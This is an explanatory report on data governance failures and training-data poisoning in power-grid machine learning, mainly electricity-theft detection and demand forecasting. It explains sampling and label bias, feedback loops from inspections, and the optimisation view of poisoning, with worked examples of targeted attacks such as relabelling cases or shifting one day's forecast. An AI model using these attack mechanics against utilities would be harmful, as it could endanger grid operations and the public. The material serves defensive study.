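# Data governance failures and training-data poisoning in AI for power grids and other critical infrastructure

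## What data do AI systems in power grids learn from, and what does governing it involve?

Companies that run power grids use artificial intelligence to forecast demand, find electricity theft, detect intruders on their networks and work out which equipment is close to failing. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn from past records instead of following rules an engineer wrote. These records, called training data, come from meters, sensors, repair crews and inspectors. Errors and gaps in the records tend to carry over into the model. Some come from carelessness, such as a clock set an hour off or an inspection that nobody wrote up. Others come from data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the records to change how the model behaves. Data governance means the rules, roles and checks that determine who may collect, change, label, share and use data, and how an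 organisation assures its quality.

Water, gas and transport raise the same problem. Like electricity, they are critical infrastructure, meaning that their failure would endanger public safety or the economy.

### How a grid runs

A grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much as customers are using at every moment. When they fall short, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its target, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. Small dips are routine, but a deep one makes protective equipment disconnect customers and sometimes power stations, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

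A system operator keeps electricity supply and demand in balance. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, matches roughly 1,250 generating units to the demand of more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Large units can take hours to start, so operators decide the day before which ones to have ready. During the day they tell particular units to raise or lower their output, which engineers call dispatch. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that Hendrik Hamann, an AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a US Department of Energy summit in July 2026 that the uncertainties operators plan around can produce billions of plausible scenarios, of which they analyse a handful. He counts about 50 million transformers and 7 million miles of wire in the system.

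Operators monitor the grid from a control room. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) network brings in voltages, power flows and switch positions every few seconds, and phasor measurement units report many times a second from selected points. These measurements are incomplete and noisy, so software uses them to estimate the voltages and flows across the whole grid, a calculation called state estimation. The computers, controllers and sensors that run physical equipment are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office systems.

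Operators have much less data on local networks. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that in many parts of Germany, the companies that run these networks know very little about the state of individual lines. The utility Stadtwerk am See could test an AI voltage controller only after extensive measuring equipment had been installed. Smart meters fill part of this gap by recording each customer's consumption, commonly every 15 minutes to an hour, and sending it in automatically.

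### What AI does there, and how widely

Some of the first applications of machine learning to power systems used neural networks to predict short-term electricity demand, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. A forecasting model uses past demand, weather and the time of day to predict demand for the coming hours or days. Similar models predict wind and solar output.

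Theft detection uses consumption histories and past inspection results to list customers the utility should visit. Intrusion detection learns from normal network traffic and sensor readings and raises an alarm when new data depart from them. Predictive maintenance estimates which equipment will fail, and it has some field results. Entergy Louisiana uses smart-meter data to predict when neighbourhood transformers are near failure, and Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, credit the system with preventing 536 outages. Operator support is newer. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that pulls keywords from free-text outage reports and matches them to grid and weather data, which staff otherwise do by hand under time pressure. The American Public Power Association, summarising a white paper on AI in real-time operations, cites growing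 demands on control-room staff as one reason many are considering such tools.

AI systems in power grids differ in where they get the correct answers they learn from. Demand forecasting models get them automatically, because meters later record the actual demand. Theft detection models need training examples labeled "theft" or "no theft", and those labels exist only where an inspector has recorded a finding. Maintenance models depend on crews recording what failed and why. Intrusion detection is harder because a given utility may have few or no recorded attacks to learn from. Developers often train the model on normal activity instead and hope that no intruder was present when the data was collected.

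Surveys suggest that much of this is in everyday use. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* puts the share of utilities using AI at 62% for demand forecasting and 53% for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. In April 2026, Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities, who described inspections, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management as their most mature uses of AI, and planning as less mature (reported in T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*). Because these executives were describing their own companies to consultants, the figures are better evidence of how many firms have bought AI tools than of how much they depend on them. Stewart and colleagues found that utilities were still cautious about letting AI operate the grid without a person.

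Regulators don't fully know how utilities use AI either. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due in 60 days (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The order covers electric, gas and water companies (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, 2026). The following month, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked his state's regulator for a similar review that would include metering and outside vendors. Tong said his office knows the utilities use AI, but the extent is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

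Waterworks, gas pipelines and city traffic lights are built much like power grids, with sensors at the bottom, controllers above them, a supervisory system and an archive of measurements. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts AI by those layers. Predictive models are mostly close to the equipment, and large language models are mostly on the business network. Water can be stored in tanks and gas can be stored under pressure in pipes, so their operators have hours to respond where a grid operator may have seconds. But a waterworks also doses chemicals, and restarting the pumps does not undo a wrong dose. In transport, a bad signal can cause a collision.

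### One reading, from the house to the dispatcher

Take a house that uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours between six and seven o'clock on a January evening.

The meter measures the energy, stamps the reading with a time and stores it. The reading may already be wrong at this point. If a resident has wired the heating around the meter, it might record 0.4 instead of 1.2. If an installer registered the meter to the wrong address, a correct reading is recorded for the wrong home. The meter's clock may also have drifted. The data may enter a model before it leaves the house. Stewart and colleagues describe how the meter maker Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run on the devices.

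Next the reading travels, usually by radio, to a collection point and then to the utility's servers. Interference can block it, and an intruder with access to the network or the receiving server can change it. Once it arrives, software checks that it falls within plausible limits and fills any gap with an estimate, typically based on the same customer's earlier use. The database may therefore hold a figure of 1.1 that no meter recorded. Estimating is sensible for billing, and the database normally marks the figure as an estimate. Staff can also correct entries by hand.

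Then an analyst exports a few years of readings to build a training set, and joins them to weather records, tariffs and perhaps inspection results. It is easy to introduce errors at this step without noticing. The mark identifying a reading as an estimate may be lost in the export. In *Data Governance for a Responsible AI in the Power Industry* (2020), the research institute EPRI found no common practice among utilities even for reporting timestamps. If the meter table uses local time and the weather table uses universal time, the training set pairs every evening's demand with the temperature of a different hour. Analysts also thin out large data sets to make them manageable, which EPRI noted can introduce bias. Rare events will barely appear in the data, and RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* raises the possibility of erratic decisions in emergencies that the training data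 represent poorly.

Training a theft-detection model requires someone to label each house for theft. The label is one person's conclusion after a visit, and "no theft" can mean either that the inspector found none or that nobody answered the door. EPRI reported that experts did most labelling in the industry by hand, each with their own preferences, but judged that biased labelling was not yet a problem because so much power data consists of physical measurements. That reasoning is fair for voltage readings but doesn't hold for theft labels.

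Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The procedure cannot distinguish a reading that a meter measured from one that software estimated or an electricity thief manipulated, unless the training set includes that information. A vendor may train the model on its own machines, where the utility's staff cannot observe the process.

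Finally, the trained model produces tomorrow's forecast, a planner adds it to others, and an operator schedules power stations to meet the total. One house has no effect here. Its 1.2 kilowatts is about one part in 119 million of the generating capacity ERCOT reports, and system operators forecast largely from measurements of total load. Individual meters matter more to local networks and electricity retailers. Operators can also overrule a forecast that looks odd. The more worrying errors are those that thousands of meters share, such as those caused by a faulty software update or that one-hour offset across the whole table.

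The same reading also goes to other models. Forecasting, equipment monitoring, safety alerts and personal energy advice all use data from smart meters and similar devices. T&D World's *AI at the Grid Edge* presents this as an advantage because work on one use often improves the others. However, a fault in the shared data spreads to these uses just as easily.

### When live data become training data

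At first, the January reading is operational data, a live measurement that a deployed model receives. A month later, when engineers retrain the forecasting model on recent history, the same reading becomes training data. In many systems, nobody has to decide this case by case because a scheduled job takes all data up to the previous night.

Utilities have good reason to retrain their models. When customers buy electric cars and heat pumps, or a data centre opens, a model trained on older patterns of demand loses accuracy, which engineers call drift. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep refining models with new operational data. They also note that a pressure or voltage reading that would once have been short-lived may persist, in statistical form, inside a model trained on it. Correcting a bad value in the database therefore does not correct the model. Operators have to find out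 which models trained on the value and retrain them.

This also gives an attacker an indirect way to poison a model. False data injection is tampering with live measurements so that the control room or a model receives a false state of the grid. Attackers usually do this for an immediate effect, but if the archive keeps the false values and the next retraining includes them, they also poison the model without directly altering the training set. Even an alert control room may not prevent this, because the archive can keep a reading that an operator recognised as wrong and ignored.

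### The parts of data governance

Governing a data set starts with naming an owner, who has the authority to make decisions about the data and the duty to fix it. Without an owner, the metering department assumes that the forecasters clean the data, and the forecasters assume the metering department does. EPRI noted that legal ownership of customer data also varies, with some US states assigning it to the utility and others to the customer, which makes it hard to say whom a utility must inform about a new use.

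Access rules determine who can read data and, separately, who can change it. The typical failure is a shared login with permission to edit the archive. This may cause no harm for years, but when a strange value turns up, dozens of people could have entered it and there is no record of who did. EPRI recommended giving users a read-only view.

Quality checks compare readings with physical limits, neighbouring sensors and earlier readings. A sensor that freezes and repeats a plausible value will pass a check on limits alone. Labelling rules help keep human judgements consistent. If one inspector records a broken meter as theft and another records it as a fault, the model learns from conflicting labels.

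Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed it. Part of this record is easy to keep. EPRI suggested publishing each file with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. A checksum can show that a file is the one somebody approved, but not that its readings were right at the time. Following data into models is harder. EPRI found that many utilities have a group that controls the meter database and tracks who has access, but that the practice did not fully cover which models used the data. Six years later, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quoted an expert who thinks that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

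Retention rules can lead a utility to keep too little data or too much. A utility that deletes raw readings after billing can't rebuild a training set to look for the fault in it, but keeping everything would let anyone who breaks in see in detail when customers are at home and how the utility's own plant behaves.

A utility's vendor contracts determine how far it can enforce its other data governance measures. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build their own models from those that buy software or install devices that contain one. Smaller companies mostly buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to get a product changed. CISA and its partners want contracts to disclose a product's AI features, state where data go and whether the vendor may train on them, and let the operator turn the features off. Under a weak contract, a utility may never learn what data its electricity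 theft detector was trained on.

### Accident and attack

*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways an attacker can poison training data: contaminating data as sensors collect it, flipping labels, and breaking into the server that stores the training set. Accidents also corrupt data at all three points. CISA and its partners write of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", but keeping the term for deliberate corruption is clearer, because the two call for different checks. A broken meter that reports 9,000 kilowatt-hours for one evening is easy to spot, but an attacker can shift a forecast by lowering every reading in a district by 3%, and each value will look normal.

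Electricity theft falls somewhere between accidental error and deliberate poisoning. Thieves falsify meter readings on purpose to cut their bills, but most have probably never thought about the utility's models. Their false readings still go into the training set, often labeled "no theft".

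## How do careless data practices bias a model when nobody is attacking it?

Theft records are also the clearest example of a model going wrong without anyone trying to corrupt it. A utility chooses which customers to inspect, and those choices determine which labels the model can learn from.

*AI Bias in Power Systems Domain* (Eze, Ezema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bias, which repeatedly pushes predictions in the same direction for the same group, from random error, which comes from noise and favours no group. In one of its examples, a demand forecasting model trained mostly on city data keeps underestimating rural demand. Collecting more data reduces random error, but it won't correct this bias if the new data come from the same cities.

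### Inspected customers are an unusual sample

Non-technical losses are electricity that a grid delivers but nobody pays for, because of theft, broken meters or billing mistakes. Estimates for countries such as Brazil, India and Malaysia run as high as 40% of the electricity distributed. Finding the cause at any one address takes a technician's visit, so utilities inspect a minority of customers and mostly pick ones they already suspect. The inspection records therefore have sampling bias, but a theft detection model trained on them scores every customer, including kinds that technicians rarely see. Statisticians call this covariate shift when the inspected customers differ from the whole customer base in their recorded characteristics but the link between those characteristics and theft is the same in both groups.

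The best early field evidence comes from *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues, 2017), which used a Brazilian electricity provider's records on 3.6 million customers in one state. The records included 820,000 inspection results and 195 million meter readings from 2011 to 2016. About 620,000 customers had been inspected at least once, and the other 3 million had never been inspected.

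To measure how far inspected customers differed from the rest, the researchers trained a second model that ignored theft and predicted only whether a customer had been inspected. They marked each inspected customer 1 and every other customer 0. Then they used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the mark from facts in the customer file, such as location or meter type. They trained the trees on nine tenths of the customers and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. If technicians had picked addresses at random, the file would not help predict who had been inspected, and the trees would do no better than chance. The more accurate the predictions, the more the inspected customers differ from the rest.

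Plain accuracy would be a poor way to score this, since a tree that answered "never inspected" every time would be right for 83% of customers. Glauner and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{I\,U-F\,M}{\sqrt{(I+M)(U+F)(I+F)(U+M)}}$$

I and U count the inspected and uninspected customers the tree identified correctly, F counts the uninspected customers it mistook for inspected ones, and M counts the inspected customers it missed. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

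Location alone scored 0.224. Customer class (residential, commercial, rural and so on) scored 0.163, the number of wires 0.141 and the meter type 0.132, while voltage and contract status each scored below 0.1. All six facts together scored 0.273. For comparison, a tree that picked out 54% of the inspected customers and wrongly picked 27% of the others would score about 0.22. So the inspectors had favoured certain places, but not heavily enough for anyone to tell easily from the file which customers they had visited.

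Glauner and colleagues compared these scores with a proposed warning level of 0.2, which location and the full set both exceed. That level is weakly supported, because it comes from a 2014 blog post and the researchers note that the right threshold depends on the problem. The location score of 0.224 is also not clearly above 0.2, since it varied by about 0.035 between the ten tests. The results for smaller areas are more persuasive. When the researchers repeated the exercise within the state's 9 regions, 261 municipalities, 1,380 localities and 19,026 neighbourhoods, the mismatch tended to grow as the areas got smaller, and some municipalities and localities had a very strong mismatch that a statewide average hides.

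The method doesn't use the inspection results. It shows that inspected customers differ from the rest, but the claim that this makes theft predictions unreliable rests on theory, and in theory the harm depends on the type of model. Given enough data, some methods, such as logistic regression, should be unaffected, because they learn only how theft varies with a customer's characteristics. Decision trees are also sensitive to which customers are common in the training set. The theory also assumes that the utility chose addresses using only information in its files. If a technician visited a house because a neighbour phoned in a tip, and the files don't record that reason, no calculation on them can correct for it.

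### Reweighting the sample

A year later the group tried to correct the mismatch in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets* (Glauner, State and colleagues, 2018). They took 150,700 of the provider's inspected customers, each with 24 monthly readings before the latest inspection, and weighted their influence in training. Each customer's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training set. If a town has half the customers and a tenth of the inspections, each inspected customer there gets a weight of 5, and each one elsewhere gets about 0.56.

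A customer may need several weights, such as one for location and one for class. Glauner and colleagues combined them with the harmonic mean, which gives more influence to small values, to stop noisy data from producing enormous weights. Weights of 5 and 0.5 combine to 0.91, where an ordinary average would give 2.75. The harmonic mean also weakens the correction in places inspectors seldom visited.

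The model's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case of irregular use above a randomly chosen normal customer. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model scored 0.595 without weights. Weights for the shortage of theft cases, which is a separate problem, raised the score to 0.644. Adding location weights raised it to 0.714, and adding customer-class weights raised it to 0.740. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from correcting for which customers the utility had inspected.

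That is a large gain, but it is hard to interpret because the test customers had all been inspected too. Weights that make the training set resemble the whole population should help with the whole population, but there is no obvious reason they should help with other inspected customers. The researchers left an unbiased test set for future work. Experience at the Spanish utility Naturgy suggests they needed one. When researchers tried reweighting and similar methods in its theft detection system, some versions that did well on labelled records gave poor results in real inspection campaigns.

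### Labels that record past decisions

Sampling bias affects which customers have labels, but the labels themselves can also be wrong, mostly by marking thieves as honest. Glauner, Meira and colleagues (2016), in *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, list reasons a thief may be labeled "no theft": the technician took a bribe, was threatened or blackmailed, or could not find well-hidden tampering. Of the causes they list, only data-processing mistakes can also label an honest customer a thief. Because nearly all of these errors are in the same direction, they do not cancel out in a large data set.

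Naturgy's system avoids one version of the problem. According to *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection* (2019), the utility records a visit as fraud, meter fault, correct or unknown. Visits where the technician could not check the meter stay unlabeled, even though theft is quite likely in those cases. Fraud and meter faults both count as positive cases, which makes sense for a company trying to recover lost energy. But a high score from such a model means that energy is probably going unbilled, not necessarily that the customer is stealing it.

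Labeling customers nobody has visited is a bigger problem. Greek data for 1,234,509 accounts include 3,842 where technicians confirmed losses and none that anyone has confirmed to be honest, according to *Towards automated data analysis* (2026). Developers often assume that everyone else is honest. Monteiro, Castor and colleagues (2025) used a Peruvian utility's records in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Electricity Fraud Detection*, and they acknowledge that the "non-fraud" class in such data inevitably contains undetected fraud.

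The model reached a near-perfect AUC of 0.999 on its test data, but a test set with the same kind of labels cannot expose the flaw. If the model identifies a thief whom the utility never caught, that counts as a false alarm. The score measures agreement with what the utility has already found, which may be far from the truth.

A hypothetical case shows how the assumption distorts the data. Two districts each have 5,000 customers, and 2% of the customers in each are stealing electricity. The utility inspects 900 addresses in district A and 100 in district B, chosen at random within each district.

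| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Customers who steal | 100 | 100 |
| Inspections | 900 | 100 |
| Cases found | 18 | 2 |
| Cases per inspection | 2% | 2% |
| Cases per customer, counting the uninspected as honest | 0.36% | 0.04% |

Inspectors found theft equally often in both districts, but labeling uninspected customers as honest makes theft appear nine times as common in district A as in district B. The labels also distort what the model learns within each district. In B, 98 of the 100 thieves enter the training set as examples of honest consumption, and only two are labeled as thieves.

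Training only on inspected customers removes the ninefold gap, but it leaves very little evidence about B. With 100 random visits and a 2% theft rate, inspectors have a 13% chance of finding no theft there, and a model could then learn that nobody in B steals even though every label is correct.

### Missing and faulty measurements

A sensor that fails at random makes a model somewhat less accurate, but gaps that follow a pattern can bias it. Eze and colleagues point out that sensors can distort or lose readings, that a hardware or software change can alter the data partway through a record, and that some devices record only when a particular event occurs. The gaps these event-triggered devices leave are hard to notice because nothing marks the readings as missing.

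Operating data can be sparse. Greek consumption records contain 9.2 million measurements for 1.2 million accounts, or between seven and eight per account on average. *Transformer autoencoder with local attention for sparse and irregular time series* (2026) attributes the irregularity of data from the Greek distribution operator, HEDNO, to inconsistent collection practices. It adds that most research on non-technical losses uses smaller data sets with frequent readings and no such inconsistencies. A method that works on those data sets may not work on the data a utility holds. Methods are also hard to compare because there is no standard data set. In their 2016 survey, Glauner and colleagues called for a public one with hundreds of thousands of customers and inspections and at least a year of readings. Monteiro and colleagues still listed the lack of one among the field's problems in 2025.

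Analysts usually fill gaps in the data before training a model. In *A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection*, Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues (2026) replaced missing numbers in an Indonesian utility's technical and geographic records with the median, the middle value across all records. This is standard practice and does little damage when the gaps are few and scattered. But if they cluster in remote areas with poor equipment, the median makes those areas look ordinary, and the model learns that an overloaded rural transformer is typical.

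Thinning out data can remove the cause of an event and leave only its effect. To save storage, utilities often reduce the rapid readings from control-room systems and phasor units to one value per 15 minutes or hour. Eze and colleagues warn that the moments that explain a fault may be lost. For example, a transformer might fail on a hot afternoon after a series of voltage dips, each lasting a fraction of a second. A 15-minute average would hide the dips but still show the high temperature. A maintenance model trained on the reduced data would associate the failure with heat, and would miss the risk to the next transformer that suffers the same dips in winter.

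### Events too rare to learn from

Utilities want maintenance models to predict failures, but most of their equipment rarely fails, and they can't deliberately break transformers to collect examples. Developers often use simulated faults instead. Eze and colleagues note that simulations do not cover every way real equipment fails, so a genuine fault may not resemble anything in the training data. They see the same weakness in tools that advise on switching the network. Such a tool learns mostly from periods when no switching was needed, so it has the fewest examples of the situations in which an operator would want its advice.

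Eze and colleagues tested four kinds of neural network on records from a real solar plant. Each network used one, two or three weeks of data to forecast the plant's performance for the next seven days, and a forecast below a set threshold counted as a predicted fault. In results averaged over ten runs, the network with the smallest forecasting errors was almost useless at finding faults, with a Matthews coefficient within 0.07 of zero for all three input lengths. The highest coefficient, 0.25, went to a network with considerably larger errors. A network can keep its average error low by forecasting ordinary days well, because they make up most of the data.

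It is unclear how much of this the data caused. Eze and colleagues attribute it to bias in the training set, but they had no balanced version to compare it with, and a solar plant's output a week ahead depends on weather that is hard to predict from any amount of past data. The experiment does show that a low average error is not evidence that a model can find faults.

Their third case, data matching, has the same problem, though less obviously. Two companies that want to combine their records must work out, for example, that a column called "Building_energy" in one database corresponds to an entry with a different name in a shared vocabulary. A model can learn to do this from pairs of names labeled as matching or not. One experiment that Eze and colleagues cite generated 49,815 pairs, of which 103 matched. A program that rejected every pair would be right 99.8% of the time but would find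 none of the matches.

The remedy in that experiment was to copy the matching pairs at random until the two classes were equal in size, which raised accuracy from 71.80% to 90.47%. Both figures are below the 99.8% that a model would score by labelling every pair a non-match. The test may have used a more even mix of pairs, but if not, accuracy is the wrong measure, as Eze and colleagues explain. The share of true matches that the model finds would be more informative. Copying 103 examples hundreds of times also adds no new information and can lead a model to memorise those names.

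### When the world moves on

Even a representative sample goes out of date through drift, which Eze and colleagues describe by splitting the data into two parts. If W stands for what the forecaster knows, such as past demand and weather, and X for the demand it must predict, then

$$P(W, X) = P(W)\times P(X \mid W)$$

An exceptional heatwave changes P(W), because the model receives temperatures that were rare in its training data. Heat pumps change P(X | W), because an equally cold evening now produces more demand than before. Checks on incoming weather data could catch the heatwave but not the effect of heat pumps, which shows up in the forecast errors.

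Forecasters find out about those errors the next day, but a theft model's errors can go unnoticed. When thieves switch to a new method of tampering, the utility learns of it only if inspectors happen to visit someone who uses it, and the model directs inspectors toward the old methods.

The speed of drift matters too. A forecaster can handle recurring weekly and seasonal changes if its training data includes the calendar. A sudden change leaves no time to adapt. A utility can easily miss changes that develop over years, or that appear occasionally before they become normal, because no single week looks wrong.

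Eze and colleagues trained a forecasting model on German electricity demand and tested it on German and then Italian demand. Its error rose from 0.0263 to 71.7954, which they report as a 273,000% degradation. The percentage is calculated correctly, but the two errors probably aren't comparable. Their error measure has the same unit as the data, and they state no unit or scaling for either number. If both were in gigawatts, the German forecast would be off by only about 26 megawatts in a country that uses tens of gigawatts, far better than real day-ahead forecasts, and the Italian error would exceed Italy's entire demand. The German number looks like an error on demand rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a routine step before training. If the Italian data went in on another scale, the error would be huge whatever the model had learned, so the percentage is not a reliable measure of drift. It is still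 reasonable to expect a model trained on German demand to do badly in Italy, but the cause would be training on the wrong population, since demand had not changed in either country.

Eze and colleagues report a more modest, more believable result from Azeem and colleagues (2024), who improved forecasting accuracy by 7 to 15% under several kinds of drift by adjusting an existing model to new data. This takes less data and computing than training from scratch. Another approach keeps the old model in service while a new one learns from recent data, and switches only after the new one has been more accurate for some time.

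### Retraining on the model's own results

Retraining works well for demand forecasts because households use roughly the same amount of electricity whatever the utility predicted, so the old model has little effect on the new data. Inspections are different because the model's list determines where technicians go, and their findings become the next training set.

If the utility divides the next year's 1,000 inspections between the two districts according to recorded theft, it again sends 900 to A and 100 to B, and A again appears to have nine times as much theft. If it instead sends all 1,000 to the district with more recorded theft, as it might to catch the most thieves, inspectors find about 20 more cases in A and none in B. That brings the two-year total to 38 cases in A and 2 in B, a ratio of 19 to 1. The true theft rates were equal throughout, every reported case was real, and nobody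 falsified anything.

Utilities chose inspections in self-confirming ways even before they used machine learning. Endesa, another large Spanish utility, inspected customers who had recorded no consumption over a period, but few of those inspections succeeded, according to *Non-Technical Losses Reduction by Improving the Inspections Accuracy in a Power Utility*. Naturgy used the same rule, which sent technicians to empty village houses and summer apartments. It also revisited people it had caught before. Those visits often found theft but could not reveal any new pattern, according to the 2019 account of its system.

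Naturgy's machine-learning system, developed with researchers at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, did better. Up to 36% of visits found losses in campaigns aimed at customers with a contract, and sometimes more than 50% did among people whose contract had ended but whose meter was still in place. Yet the system had the old problem. At one stage it gave high scores only to customers in a single region, because the company had been most successful at finding losses there. Running separate campaigns for each region helped. *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes a further step, in which the system explains its scores so that staff can help to correct it. A bias that arises from a combination of a dozen minor characteristics is much harder for staff to spot than a bias towards one region.

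In the largest recent account, Haramaini and colleagues trained a model on records of 2.36 million customers of Indonesia's state utility, PLN, in West Java, where most meters are still read by hand once a month. Field officers then carried out 12,407 inspections and found theft in 72.0% of them, compared with 15.3% under the utility's old rules. This is strong evidence because it comes from actual visits rather than a held-out part of the same records. The higher rate means far fewer wasted trips to honest customers.

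The share of visits that find theft can't show how much theft PLN is missing, because it leaves out the addresses nobody visited. Haramaini and colleagues nonetheless treat the old 15% rate as proof that the rules left most thieves undetected. Their training data contain about 99,000 thieves and 2.26 million honest customers, or 22.8 honest customers for every thief. Unless technicians have visited most of the addresses labeled "honest", that label is partly an assumption.

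Their data preparation could also carry old inspection habits into the new model. The inputs include the customer's administrative area, and they converted such categories into numbers by target encoding, which typically replaces each category with its average recorded outcome. In the invented example, district A would become 0.0036 and district B 0.0004, so the model would receive the effect of past inspections as if it were a fact about the place. Glauner and colleagues similarly used neighbourhood inspection and theft rates, and found that these rates improved detection. The rates may well contain a real signal, since neighbours can teach each other how to tamper with a meter, but past inspection results alone can't separate that signal from the inspectors' habits.

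A utility can avoid this bias by sending some technicians to addresses chosen at random. Naturgy ruled out such exploratory campaigns because it wanted quick results. In a campaign of PLN's size, setting aside 5% of the visits would mean about 620 random inspections. If 4% of customers steal, those inspections would find around 25 thieves, while the same number of visits from the model's list would have found about 450. The utility would learn its overall theft rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but not the rate in each of West Java's 93 administrative areas, which would get fewer than seven random visits each on average.

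## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

An attacker who can alter training records can deliberately cause the kind of error that biased sampling and bad labels cause by accident. For example, a simple model might forecast tomorrow's peak demand by averaging the last ten peaks. If all ten were 100 megawatts (MW), it would forecast 100 MW. If an attacker changed one record to 200 MW, the forecast would rise to 110 MW even though customers were using no more electricity, and an operator who relied on it would prepare 10 MW of generation that nobody needed. If the attacker changed the record to zero instead, the forecast would fall to 90 MW and the operator would be 10 MW short, which is more dangerous.

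The forecast moves by the fraction of records altered times the average change to each, here one tenth of 100 MW, or 10 MW. Raising all ten records by 10 MW has the same effect without making any single record look odd. Rejecting implausible values therefore gives only limited protection. If the utility rejects anything above 130 MW, an attacker who controls one record can raise the forecast by at most 3 MW, but an attacker who controls all ten can still raise it by 30 MW. Using the median instead of the average would stop the attacker with one record, and some defences build on that idea.

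### Why the attacker's problem has two levels

Averaging is a miniature form of training. The average is the number that makes the sum of squared differences from the records as small as possible, and training a larger model likewise minimises some measure of error. Zhang and colleagues write poisoning as an optimisation problem. With a limit on the attacker's share of the records added, it is

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_t,\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\, h(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad |D_p|\le \varepsilon n$$

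D_tr is the set of honest records and D_p is the set the attacker controls. Together they contain n records, and ε is the largest fraction of them the attacker can control. θ is the model's internal numbers, h is the error that training reduces, and θ* is the value of θ that training settles on. D_t is the set of cases that will be used to judge the model, and L is the model's error on them. In the averaging example, ε is 0.1, θ* is 110 and L is the 10 MW gap between the forecast and the true peak.

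The attacker's problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the records but the utility trains the model. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that poisoned samples affect the attacker's goal only indirectly, through the parameters the model learns from them. To judge a possible change to the data, the attacker has to work out how it would change those parameters. This takes one line of arithmetic if the model is a simple average, but it can require repeating much of the training if the model is a neural network.

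The attacker also has to know or guess the training method and the honest data. Researchers often assume an attacker with complete knowledge, and call this a white-box attack. Kravchik and colleagues defend the assumption for industrial plants, arguing that state-sponsored groups commonly attack them. The assumption gives a worst case, so the results overstate what a less informed attacker could do. A crude attacker can enter false numbers without optimising them, but each record then has less effect.

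Poisoning corrupts the training data and so changes the parameters θ that a model learns, whereas evasion alters the live input to a finished model. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) uses one formula for both, in which the attacker picks the small change δ to the input that makes the error largest. The formula holds θ fixed, which is right for evasion but not for poisoning, where θ changes with δ. An evasion attack ends when the false input stops, but a poisoned model stays wrong on unaltered input until someone retrains it on clean data.

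Agah and colleagues argue that power-grid researchers have neglected poisoning because they assume training is secure. Their short review covers nine studies of evasion and eight of poisoning, which is hardly evidence of neglect. Their explanation is still plausible, since a utility's archive looks much safer than a sensor in a field.

The formula does not specify how large ε must be, which depends on the task. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that adding 3% poisoned data could raise a model's error from 12% to 23% on a set of film reviews, while two image data sets resisted attack with only a simple defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that tasks needing more data tolerate a smaller share of poison. For example, if the most efficient learner needs about 1,000 honest examples to master a task, attacks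 would become potentially too strong for any defence at around one poisoned record in 1,000. The conjecture gives only an order of magnitude, and an undefended model can fail at a much smaller share.

### Errors everywhere, in one place, or on cue

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard classification of attacks on machine learning. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts poisoning attacks partly by the attacker's goal.

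Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes a model worse on everything until it is useless. A forecaster that predicts the same average every day can suffer only this kind, because poisoning that shifts the average changes every forecast. Monitoring a model's ordinary accuracy will usually reveal indiscriminate poisoning.

Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong about a few chosen cases, and it works only if the model can treat cases differently. Suppose the forecaster keeps a separate average for each day of the week, based on ten weeks of records. Adding 100 MW to one Sunday raises the Sunday forecast by 10 MW and leaves the other six days correct. The attacker changes one record in 70, and the average error over the week is only 1.4 MW, which a manager might well attribute to the weather. In the invented example of two districts with equal theft, inspectors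 found two thieves in district B. Relabeling those two cases as honest would change 0.2% of the 1,000 inspection results and erase all recorded theft in the district.

Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". They also cite an impossibility result for defences against attacks on a whole subgroup of cases.

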